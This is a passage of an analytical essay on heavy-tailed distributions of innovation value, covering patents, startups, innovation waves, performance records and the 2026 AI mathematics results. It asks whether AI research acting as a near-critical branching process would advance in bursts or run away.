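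Scherer and colleagues described each tail by fitting a line to roughly the most valuable quarter of cases. The number of cases worth more than *V* falls as V^(−a), where *a* is the tail index, so a lower index means a more unequal tail. The index is one less than the exponent of the corresponding probability distribution. Cascade sizes at the critical point of a branching process have an exponent of 1.5, and therefore an index of 0.5.

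| Data | Cases | Share of value in the top tenth | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, American inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents licensed by six American universities | 350–466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startups, first sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups, second sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
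| Technology companies after going public | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

Only the drugs have an index above 1. At or below 1, a pure power law has no finite mean, so the average keeps rising as the sample grows. With an index of 0.7, the best of 1,000 patents is typically about 27 times as valuable as the best of 100, and the average value per patent is almost three times as high in the larger group. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) concludes that a funder cannot remove the risk by backing many projects, and should not judge a programme by how many of them fail.

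### Lognormal or power law

The data do not follow a power law over their whole range. On logarithmic axes the points curve downwards, and only the top part is nearly straight. Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal usually fitted best. *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997) also found that a lognormal fitted the most valuable German patents better than a power law or one other skewed curve.

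Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, reached a different conclusion about the tail. They used extreme-value statistics, which estimate how a distribution behaves at its upper end without assuming a shape for the rest. They relied mainly on the Hill estimator, which is similar to the formula that Clauset and colleagues use, and applied it to two large collections of European and American patent citations, a small set of patents on CT scanners, and Harvard's licence revenues. For Dutch and British surveys in which owners estimated the value of their patents, they used a related method for grouped data.

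They agree that the full distributions resemble a lognormal, but argue that the tails are heavier than a lognormal's. The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations but only about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, so the mean value of a patent may not be finite.

The gap between these two estimates is a reason to be cautious about using citations to measure the size of an innovation. If citations and value ranked patents in the same order, value would have to rise as somewhere between the third and the eighth power of citations to produce both tails, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth at least eight times as much.

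The return on a patent is the size of a single event, not of a cascade, so its distribution does not by itself indicate a critical branching process, even though an index of 0.6 to 1 corresponds to an exponent of 1.6 to 2, close to the critical value of 3/2.

The share prices of young companies suggest how such tails can arise without cascades. Scherer and colleagues followed 53 technology companies that went public in the mid-1980s and survived until the end of 1995. For the top quarter of them, the tail index fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.95 in 1991 and 0.72 in 1995. Prices had mostly moved at random from month to month, and an early rise significantly predicted a later one in only six companies. Random percentage changes, compounded for long enough, were therefore enough to create extreme inequality. The falling index also means that the steepness of the tail depends on when it is measured,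 as it does for citations.

Ordinary project risk alone cannot explain the inequality. In earlier research on 16 companies, 57% of projects succeeded technically, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those made an adequate profit. Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that had the same potential profit and differed only in their odds of passing these three stages. The top tenth earned just 24% of all profits. Their more detailed simulations suggest that opportunities are very unequal before anyone starts work on them.

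### Whether basic innovations come in waves

Economists have long disputed the timing of innovations. Some believe that capitalist economies rise and fall in long waves of about fifty years, driven by clusters of basic innovations, which open up new industries. Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that companies neglect radical ideas while existing products are profitable and adopt them in depressions, when they have little choice.

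Chance alone produces some clusters. If basic innovations arrive independently at an average rate of two a year, about one year in seven will have none and one in twenty will have five or more. In such a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean, so evidence of clustering requires a larger variance. Silverberg (2003) explains in *Long Waves* that most earlier studies had not made this comparison. Some had also divided history into periods according to the waves they were trying to detect, which could make random fluctuations look like evidence. A rising trend can also mislead, and Silverberg and Doris Lehnert had found that the rate of basic innovation grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year, depending on the list.

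In *Breaking the waves* (2003), Silverberg and Verspagen merged earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once and giving it the earliest date. They fitted a Poisson model with a changing trend and a negative binomial model, in which the underlying rate also varies at random. The negative binomial model fitted significantly better, so basic innovations cluster more than independent events would.

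Silverberg and Verspagen found no support for stronger kinds of clustering. The clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and there was no sign that they persisted or that one innovation triggered the next. They concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supported.

De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, disagree about the regularity. They fitted a Poisson model with built-in cycles to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The 61-year cycle could have repeated only three and a half times in that period, which is very little evidence for a cycle. Even if the cycles are real, they would not support criticality, because a critical system has no preferred period. Regular cycles would look more like the sawtooth pattern of the sandpile with facilitation.

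The missing knock-on effects count more directly against the idea that basic innovations form near-critical cascades. If each innovation triggered almost one other within a few years, a busy period would usually lead to another. Slower triggering is harder to rule out. Silverberg and Lehnert found that innovative activity was essentially uncorrelated with productivity growth at the time but predicted it well 20 to 30 years later. If innovations take that long to affect other innovations, two centuries of data contain fewer than a dozen generations of innovations.

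The lists are also weak evidence. Experts chose most of the entries, and the date of an innovation is often disputable. Every entry counts equally, regardless of its importance, and the lists omit the thousands of smaller improvements that might belong to a cascade. *Long Waves* therefore recommends treating innovations as a continuum of sizes, as in the percolation models, instead of separating radical ones from the rest.

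### Patents that succeed where others have succeeded

Patents are far more numerous than basic innovations and have exact dates. In *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues used about five million American patents published from 1980 to 2013 to study whether success in one area of technology makes later success more likely.

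They sorted the patents into eight broad categories. A patent counts as a success in a category if, within five years, it receives more than 80% as many citations from that category as the leading patent of the same year and origin. In their model, the chance that the next patent is a success in category *h* is

P_h = (θ_h + Σ γ_jh S_j) / (c + t).

Here *t* is the number of patents so far, S_j is the number of past successes in category *j*, and γ_jh measures how strongly those successes help category *h*. The constants θ_h and *c* set the initial chance.

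The number of successes in each category grew roughly as t^0.69, so ten times as many patents brought about five times as many successes, and the chance that a given patent would succeed fell by half. The categories also affected one another. On a scale from 0 (only successes in the same category matter) to 1 (all categories matter equally), the best estimate was 0.64. Aletti and colleagues acknowledge that outside influences on all eight categories could produce some of the similarity among them.

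They call the pattern "subcritical reinforcement", meaning only that successes grow more slowly than patents. The term does not imply that *m* is below 1. In the model, each success adds about 0.69/t to the expected number of successes at the next patent. These contributions shrink but never stop, and they add up to 1.6 further successes every time the number of patents grows tenfold. A success can therefore have any number of direct descendants, given enough time.

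The definition of success may cause part of the slowdown. Aletti and colleagues say that comparing each patent with the most-cited patent in its group does not impose the pattern. But if citations have a power-law tail, the number of patents close to the leader hardly depends on the size of the group. With the tail indices that Silverberg and Verspagen found for citations, only two or three patents would typically pass 80% of the leader's citation count, whether the group contained 1,000 patents or 100,000. As patenting expanded, the success rate would therefore fall even if past successes had no effect on later ones.

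### Avalanches on a mathematics website

Patents record the results of research months or years after the work, but online data let researchers follow people solving problems together almost minute by minute. In *The mechanisms of self-organised criticality in social processes of knowledge creation*, Tadić, Mitrović Dankulov and Melnik studied the first 15 months of a question-and-answer site about mathematics, when about 13,000 users posted 22,000 questions and 180,000 answers.

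In this study, an avalanche is an unbroken run of ten-minute intervals that each contain at least one post, and its size is the number of posts in the run. Sizes spanned several orders of magnitude. The size exponents ranged from 1.33 to 1.93 across the real data and a series of simulations, depending on how users' expertise was distributed and how quickly new users arrived. Durations in the real data had an exponent of 2 for avalanches longer than about 100 minutes. A critical branching process would have exponents of 3/2 for size and 2 for duration.

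In the simulations, users arrived at the same times as the real ones, posted questions, and answered those that matched their expertise. When Tadić and colleagues shuffled the arrivals, more people came to the site early on and large avalanches became more common. Avalanche sizes stayed close to those in the real data when users instead answered questions at random, regardless of expertise. The researchers conclude that new arrivals and the way people respond to them are the main cause of the clustering, while expertise affects the exponents and the shape of large avalanches.

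The arrival of new users drives this system, much as adding grains drives the sandpile model, but new users can arrive before the last avalanche has ended. If a newcomer asks an unrelated question during a busy hour, the method counts it as part of the avalanche already under way.

Even independent posts would form long runs. At the site's average of about three posts per interval, they would leave fewer than one interval in twenty empty, and a typical run would last three or four hours and contain about 70 posts. If the rate were constant, run sizes would have an exponential tail, not a power law. But the data mix periods with very different rates, because the site was growing and people post less at night. A simulation with the real hourly totals and no replies would show how much of the power law comes from this mixture. Shuffling the arrivals does not isolate this effect, because the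 simulated users still respond to one another.

The site also provides a rough measure of innovation. Users label each question with up to five topics, such as probability or graph theory, and Tadić and colleagues counted each new combination of topics as an innovation. After an initial surge, innovations grew in proportion to total activity, at about one for every 32 posts. In their interpretation, the search for new combinations drives the activity. The reverse is also possible, since more posts would produce more combinations even if nobody was looking for them.

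### Runs of the new and the familiar

*Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (Santoro, Petri and Tria, 2025) uses "avalanche" in a quite different sense. It treats a record as a sequence of items and marks each item as new if it has not appeared before. An avalanche of novelties is an unbroken run of new items, and an avalanche of non-novelties is an unbroken run of familiar ones. An item in either kind of run need not have triggered the next. In the sequence A, B, A, C, D, A, A, B, E, the familiar runs are the second A on its own and the later A, A, B.

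The records include songs played on the music site LastFM, software projects on GitHub, hashtags on Twitter, Wikipedia pages and a large collection of English books. In all of them, runs of new items were short and varied in length by only about a factor of ten. The runs of familiar items between novelties varied in length by several orders of magnitude, and these are the long avalanches in this study.

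Santoro and colleagues compared the runs with an urn model in which each novelty makes others possible. Someone draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with extra balls. With the settings for GitHub projects, each draw adds 29 balls. If the ball's colour has been drawn before, all 29 have that colour. If not, six have that colour and the other 23 have colours that were not in the urn before. The number of different colours drawn then grows roughly as the 0.76 power of the number of draws, so novelties keep appearing but become rarer.

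They chose the model's settings to match the growth in the number of distinct items, then checked whether the model also predicted the lengths of the runs. Its predictions were almost perfect for GitHub and Twitter, where long runs of familiar items were about as rare as in an exponential distribution. LastFM had slightly more long runs than predicted, and Wikipedia and the books had many more.

Most of the difference arises because the collections join separate pages or books into one sequence. The urn model fitted a single Wikipedia page well. When Santoro and colleagues simulated each page or book separately and joined the results end to end, they reproduced the heavy tails of both collections. Only the excess of short runs in the books remained unexplained. The model does not have to be near a critical point to produce these tails. A novelty in these records is new only to the sequence,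 so an old song counts as new the first time someone in the data plays it.

### Records in nine fields

Performance records avoid that problem, because a record is better than everything before it by a measure that everyone in the field uses. Yin and Wang assembled the largest collection of this kind, with more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks:

| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
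| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science competitions | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science competitions | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on very hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 racing circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

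The AI results come from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores. In the wheel-building experiments, 280 volunteers worked in 56 chains, and each chain made 25 attempts at a physical wheel. The study measures time by the number of attempts at a task, not by years.

Three regularities appeared in all nine fields. The first was in the waiting times between records, whose distribution had a tail close to a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3. Most waits were short, but some were extremely long, and most attempts took place during the long ones.

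In all nine fields, the number of records also grew faster than ln *n* but slower than in proportion to *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts. It would grow as ln *n* if every attempt were an independent draw from the same distribution, because the *n*th attempt would then have a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. It would grow in proportion to *n* if every attempt had the same fixed chance of beating the current best.

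Finally, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer it was likely to wait for the next one. Good and bad spells therefore did not average out quickly, and two tasks in the same field could have very different histories. The variance in the number of records grew approximately as the square of the mean, whereas independent records would have a variance no larger than the mean.

### Easy parts and hard parts

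Yin and Wang explain all three regularities with a model that has two modes of innovation. A solution consists of very many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of the scores. With a fixed probability, an innovator makes a radical attempt and draws new scores for all the components. Otherwise the innovator works on a single component of the best existing solution, trying one random replacement after another until one is better, then moves to the next.

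Refinement alone is enough to produce long waits. If a component has a score of *x*, a random replacement beats it with a probability of 1 − *x*. A component at 0.5 takes two tries on average, but one at 0.99 takes 100. Since the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that a component is still not improved after *w* tries is

∫₀¹ x^w dx = 1/(w + 1).

The frequency of a wait of length *w* therefore falls as 1/w², a power law with an exponent of 2. For the longest waits, where radical attempts also have time to contribute, the exponent rises to 3.

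The average of such waits is infinite in principle, but in a history of *n* attempts no wait can be longer than *n*, which keeps the average near ln *n*. Dividing *n* attempts by this average wait gives about n/ln n records. Yin and Wang's full result for the number of records is

S_n ~ p_i n/ln n + (1 − p_i) ln n,

where p_i is the share of attempts that are refinements. For large *n*, the first term is far larger. The three growth laws diverge quickly:

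| Attempts | Independent draws (ln *n*) | Two-mode model (n/ln n) | Fixed chance (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 145 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 72,000 | 1,000,000 |

These are growth rates, not exact counts, since each law also has a constant in front of it.

The dependence on recent history has the same cause. A long run of failures suggests that the current component is already very good. After 99 failed replacements, there is an even chance that at least 100 more will fail. Once a replacement succeeds, attention moves to a component that is probably much easier to improve, and several records may follow quickly.

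The bursts therefore come from a mixture of easy and hard components and don't require tuning to a critical value. The main predictions are the same for any share of refinements above zero, even without radical attempts. In cascade terms, each refinement is eventually followed by exactly one more, as in the one-dimensional sandpile, so only the waiting time varies. These waiting times follow a power law, but they don't affect the size of a cascade in the branching process.

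The model needs an endless supply of new components. If the supply were limited, innovators would have to return to parts they had already improved, and each round would take longer than the last. Many AI benchmarks also have a maximum score, so records on them must eventually stop, however many ideas remain.

### How well the records support the model

Yin and Wang tested two further predictions. If everyone can see the best solution, everyone can refine it, so openness should produce more records. Entries were public from the beginning in some of the programming contests and secret for the first two days in others. Open phases had about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases over the same interval. Records also became more frequent when closed contests opened, although they usually become less frequent as a contest goes on. This is fairly strong evidence that access to the best solution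 matters.

The other prediction is that the current record holder has a growing advantage when solutions are secret. The holder can refine the best solution, so their chance of success falls only as 1/ln *n*, while everyone else has to beat it without seeing it, so their chance falls as 1/*n*. In closed data science competitions, record holders' success rate stayed nearly constant while that of the others fell roughly as predicted. But record holders may also be better at the task, which would create a gap even if everyone could see the same solutions. Yin and Wang suggest that the same advantage could apply to AI companies that keep their best models private.

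The patterns agree closely across nine very different fields, so they are unlikely to come from the peculiarities of one database. However, Kaggle alone supplies 85% of the attempts, with about 2,800 per competition, while an AI benchmark averages only 27. With 27 attempts, independent draws would give about four records and n/ln n is about eight, so the growth laws don't diverge widely over such short histories. Researchers also tend not to publish methods that perform worse than existing ones. If many failed attempts are missing from the AI data, the true waits between records were longer than they appear.

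Differences between tasks could produce some of the same patterns. Suppose records on each task arrive at random, but at a higher rate on some tasks than on others. A long wait so far then suggests a slow task, which will probably have a long wait ahead too. The variance across tasks also grows as the square of the mean. Distinguishing these effects from a real dependence on recent history requires looking for that dependence within individual tasks.

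Counting records also doesn't measure the size of each improvement. Raising the best accuracy on an AI benchmark from 90.0% to 90.1% counts as one record, as does raising it from 60% to 90%. The study therefore shows bursts in the number of advances, but a burst of ten records may bring less progress than a single record after a long wait. The effect of openness is similarly uncertain, because 2.3 times as many records could be mostly small changes to other people's solutions. Measuring the improvements would require a common scale for lap times, protein models and benchmark scores, and none is obvious.

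## How unevenly sized the advances in AI have been

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether AI progress is lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. A team that made a very large advance might jump far ahead of everyone else, but if most advances are small, many teams should stay at similar levels even if they all improve quickly.

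### The argument over lumps

Yudkowsky's best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the program discarded all human knowledge of Go and still improved extremely fast. It did so without redesigning itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that sudden jumps do not even require self-improvement.

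Hanson replied that one extreme event is weak evidence about a distribution. A single huge earthquake should not much change estimates of how earthquake sizes are distributed, although two large lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier version of the program, was a lump, but thought it was in line with the previous 70 years of computing. He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths overall progress.

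Lumpiness also affects how much warning people would get. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it requires a single discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance that it arrives within 20 years is just under 10%. If it requires ten discoveries in sequence, each taking 20 years on average, the chance is about one in nine million. This assumes that early discoveries do not speed up later ones, which is doubtful when AI helps with AI research. In 2019, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which already looks far too long.

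Hanson proposed using citations to test whether advances in machine learning are unusually lumpy. If so, citations should be spread more unequally across papers in machine learning than in other fields. Hanson expected no large difference, because citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields.

The test would miss differences in lumpiness between fields if citations depended on an advance's rank within its field and not on its size, because all fields would then have similar curves. Hanson recognized this possibility but thought it unlikely. But under the shared curve, the top tenth of papers receive about 44% of citations, whereas the top tenth of patents in the surveys by Scherer and colleagues had more than 80% of the value. Citations can therefore make advances look much more equal than they are.

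Readers raised other objections in the comments on Overcoming Bias. One argued that AI might have a threshold of self-improvement beyond which progress explodes. Past citations would then look ordinary because nobody had crossed the threshold yet. Another reader compared this to the first nuclear bomb, whose explosive yield stayed at zero through many small improvements and then jumped to 22 kilotons.

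Hanson answered that anyone who offers AlphaGo Zero as evidence is claiming that AI has already crossed some relevant threshold. This is a fair reply to Yudkowsky's example, but it does not make the citation test a reliable guide to what lies beyond a threshold. A third objection was that companies keep their most important work secret. Hanson pointed out that people who call AI progress lumpy usually cite published results. That answer is weaker now that companies do some of their most impressive work with unreleased models.

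### Two changes that brought most of the gains

The computing power an advance saves measures its size more directly than citations do. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to train an equally accurate model, its compute-equivalent gain is ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to investigate an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

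They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its contribution. Using small transformers, they varied five components, including the optimizer, which adjusts the model during training, and the way the model represents word order. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested improvements raised the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

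Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. For each design, the avoidable part of the prediction error fell as a power of the training compute *C*. The exponent was −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.089 for transformers built in an early style. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. Dividing by *C* gives the gain from switching:

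gain ∝ C^0.33.

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to transformers gave a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute levels and a 352-fold gain at 2023 levels.

The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Under a rule from 2020, a developer with a hundred times more compute would make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. Research on a model called Chinchilla showed in 2022 that both should grow roughly tenfold. For large models, the old rule also becomes less efficient as compute increases.

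| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the reconstructed total. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

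Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trends suggest. But a large invention can have a gradual effect. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models, so the advantage would have grown by about 60% a year without any further invention. A smooth trend in efficiency therefore does not show that many small ideas produced it.

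The evidence partly supports each side of the dispute. Most of the measured gain came from very few ideas, but it did not come all at once, and developers with the most compute benefited most. It may also be hard to tell from small experiments how important such an idea is.

The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and training them took tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 level. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the small-scale results fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes still accounted for most of it. Engineers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out later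 gains from training models to reason.

How large an advance the transformer looks also depends on what one counts as part of it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, points out that many researchers had already worked on attention, its central mechanism, before 2017. One AI researcher told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If the work on attention is counted separately, the transformer would look like a smaller advance with several predecessors.

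### Three possible tests for self-organized criticality

Runchey, in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, asks whether the sizes of AI advances could reveal self-organized criticality. A test would need at least a few hundred events, spanning two or three orders of magnitude. The inputs that drive progress would have to be roughly interchangeable, like grains of sand, and "size" would have to mean the same thing throughout. Runchey considers three kinds of data and finds that none meets all these requirements:

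| Event | Number available | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| A new record on an AI benchmark | Thousands | Size depends on how much room for improvement is left |
| The largest gain during a doubling of training compute | 25–30 since about 2010 | Too few events from any one kind of AI system |
| A new capability that reaches ordinary users | About a dozen | No agreed unit of size |

Benchmark records are plentiful, but their jumps are hard to compare because a test at 30% leaves room for larger gains than one at 95%. A common correction measures changes in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. By this measure, a gain from 98% to 99% is about 18 times as large as a gain from 50% to 51%. But the correction assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 99%, and the formula would give the wrong size for gains near that limit.

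Compute is a more natural counterpart to grains of sand, because a model's abilities depend on it in a fairly regular way. However, doubling compute had a different effect on the image-recognition networks of 2012 than it has on today's language models. Restricting the data to transformers would leave perhaps 15 to 30 of the largest training runs, far too few to identify a power law. Another difficulty, from the work of Gundlach and colleagues, is that an algorithm's value changes with the compute available to use it.

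Releases of user-facing capabilities, such as ChatGPT in 2022, are closest to what people mean by a breakthrough. Analysts could measure their effects by revenue, productivity or share prices, but the ranking of events would depend on the measure. It is also unclear whether the grains in the sandpile model should represent research results, engineers' hours or money.

Even perfect data of these kinds would not establish whether advances in AI show self-organized criticality. Runchey treats a power law with an exponent between about one and three as the sign of it, but other processes can produce the same exponents. All three tests also measure single advances, not the links between them.

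### The mathematical results of 2026

AI's recent results in mathematics are a good case for testing whether one advance led to another, because mathematicians usually state which earlier work they used. The results could form a cascade, in which one proof makes the next possible. They could also have a common cause, such as a stronger model that solves many unrelated problems.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), the disproof had inspired further work by August, which would make it the start of a small cascade. But the ten new results OpenAI announced that month came from fields as different as group theory and quantum complexity, which suggests a common cause rather than a cascade.

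The same is true of most of the 722 papers, on 372 open problems, that OpenAI released on October 6. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to one internal model, which used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result on average. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. An agent working alone on one of these problems does not need the other agents' results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

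Patel calls the surge in mathematics an avalanche, but attributes it to a rise in the models' general ability. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. A rise in ability is a common cause of many solutions, whereas in a sandpile avalanche each toppling sets off the next. Even a modest improvement can produce a surge if many open problems are only slightly too hard for the current model, because a slightly better one can then solve hundreds of them at once.

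Some results in the October release depended on others in it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four papers in the release cite the one that proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Another proof, about whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, uses two other new results from the release. These six links alone would make *m* about 0.02 within the release's 372 problems. Because they are examples rather than a full count, the true value is probably higher, and it would rise further as later work built on the release.

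### A traceable chain, and a misleading one

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. It places all the zeros in a certain vertical strip on the strip's central line. The quasi-Riemann proof excluded zeros from the outer eighth of the strip on each side. Related results followed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
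| October 6 | No zeros of the zeta function in the outer eighths of the strip |
| October 12 | A narrower zero-free region for the zeta functions of all number fields |
| October 20 | A wider zero-free region for a larger class of functions |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis and its generalized form |
| November 29 | The full hypothesis for many number fields, called totally real fields |

Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes most of this sequence. The papers show a more complicated picture than the single chain suggested by the dates. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, obtained the October 12 result with AxiomProver, an AI system that writes and checks proofs. Thorner followed a strategy from recent work on a different problem, Artin's primitive root conjecture. OpenAI's proof from six days earlier may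 be an indirect source, but Thorner does not present it as the model for the new proof.

The link to the November 29 result is much clearer. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extends the method that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude used for the generalized hypothesis. It also uses a zero-free region from a later version of Thorner's work. It therefore has at least two parents from the previous seven weeks, along with older ones. A generation time of weeks is very short for mathematics, where follow-up work can take years.

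AI results can also have human offspring. Claude had shown that more than 67% of the zeros lie on the central line, and in September *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (Lamzouri, 2026) gave a shorter proof. The new proof counts as an offspring if we count proofs as events, but not if we count theorems, because it establishes nothing beyond what Claude had already proved.

The same problem provides an unusually long record of progress. By 1974, mathematicians had proved that more than a third of the zeros were on the line. The proved share had passed two-fifths by 1989 and was nearly 42% before Claude's result. It then rose to 67%, and to 100% in November. After half a century of small gains, these were two very large lumps in a row, which Hanson had said would be stronger evidence. However, Claude contributed to both, so they are not independent, and one famous problem is a selective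 sample.

The relative sizes of the steps depend on the measure. The October 6 proof cleared only a quarter of the strip, but the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from it. By that standard, it was a larger advance than the full proof in November. The article also describes the October proof as a synthesis of known ideas, some of them from Radziwiłł and a colleague.

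### Records that would separate a cascade from a common cause

Citations and computer-checked proofs would be a good start. A proof in the language Lean specifies the earlier theorems it uses, so a computer can trace those links exactly. But it does not necessarily show where a method came from, because someone can borrow the idea of a proof without using its theorem, as Thorner borrowed a strategy. Tracing such links would require the prompts, the papers the model read, and the mathematicians' own accounts. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, according to Leech and colleagues.

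The date of each discovery also matters. When a company announces hundreds of results on one day, readers can't tell which came first, and independent results look like a burst even if the model found them steadily over several months.

OpenAI could measure the links more directly by giving the same model the roughly 3,600 problems it failed to solve, once with the new results and once without. Suppose the model solved 60 problems with the results and 20 without. The extra 40 would be offspring of the original 372, or about 0.11 per original result. This would be a lower bound on *m*, because it leaves out problems that nobody had thought to ask before. Giving a stronger model the same problems without the new results would show how many it could solve through greater ability alone.

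## Would AI research near the critical point burst or run away?

The argument that AI research will advance in bursts has three premises:

1. Improvements in AI trigger further improvements.
2. Each one directly triggers, on average, very nearly one more, so *m* is close to 1.
3. Some feedback keeps *m* there.

Whether AI research would burst or run away depends mostly on the third premise, which has the least evidence. If that premise is false, nothing prevents *m* from rising past 1.

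### Whether each improvement triggers about one more

Improvements in AI clearly trigger others, because AI systems already help to build their successors, though people still do much of the work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. But AI doesn't have to work autonomously for one improvement to trigger another. If a coding assistant helps a researcher make a discovery in a month instead of a year, the advances behind the assistant helped to trigger that discovery.

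Nobody has measured *m* for AI research, but METR's figures for Anthropic allow a rough calculation. Anthropic's models are improving at about 1.9 times their earlier pace, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI. AI would then account for 0.72 of the 1.9, or 38% of current progress. In a steady subcritical system, *m* equals the share of events that earlier events triggered, so AI assistance would contribute about 0.38 to *m*. If nothing else contributed, the average cascade would have fewer than two events.

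The true value is probably higher, because researchers also build on earlier ideas without help from AI, and AI was already giving some help during the earlier period. While research is speeding up, the share also underestimates *m* because many recent improvements have not yet had time to lead to others. Correcting for these effects could bring *m* close to 1 or well past it. A power law over four orders of magnitude requires *m* to be within about 1% of the critical point, and no existing measurement is nearly that precise.

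### Whether anything holds the branching number near 1

Harder problems, scarce computing power and slow training could restrain a cascade. But a restraint can hold *m* near 1 only if it strengthens after a large cascade and weakens after a quiet period.

Harder problems act as a brake that tightens as research speeds up, which is what self-organized criticality requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI therefore has to give researchers more and more help just to keep progress at its new, faster pace. But the brake loosens only when a new approach opens up easier problems, which could happen next month or in ten years. Research would therefore at best hover around the critical point, as the forest does.

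Scarce compute works differently. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45.

With the same compute, ten times as much labour speeds up progress only 3.5 times. This is a strong limit, but companies can ease it by buying more chips. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. The limit would then weaken as a cascade grew, whereas self-tuning requires it to strengthen.

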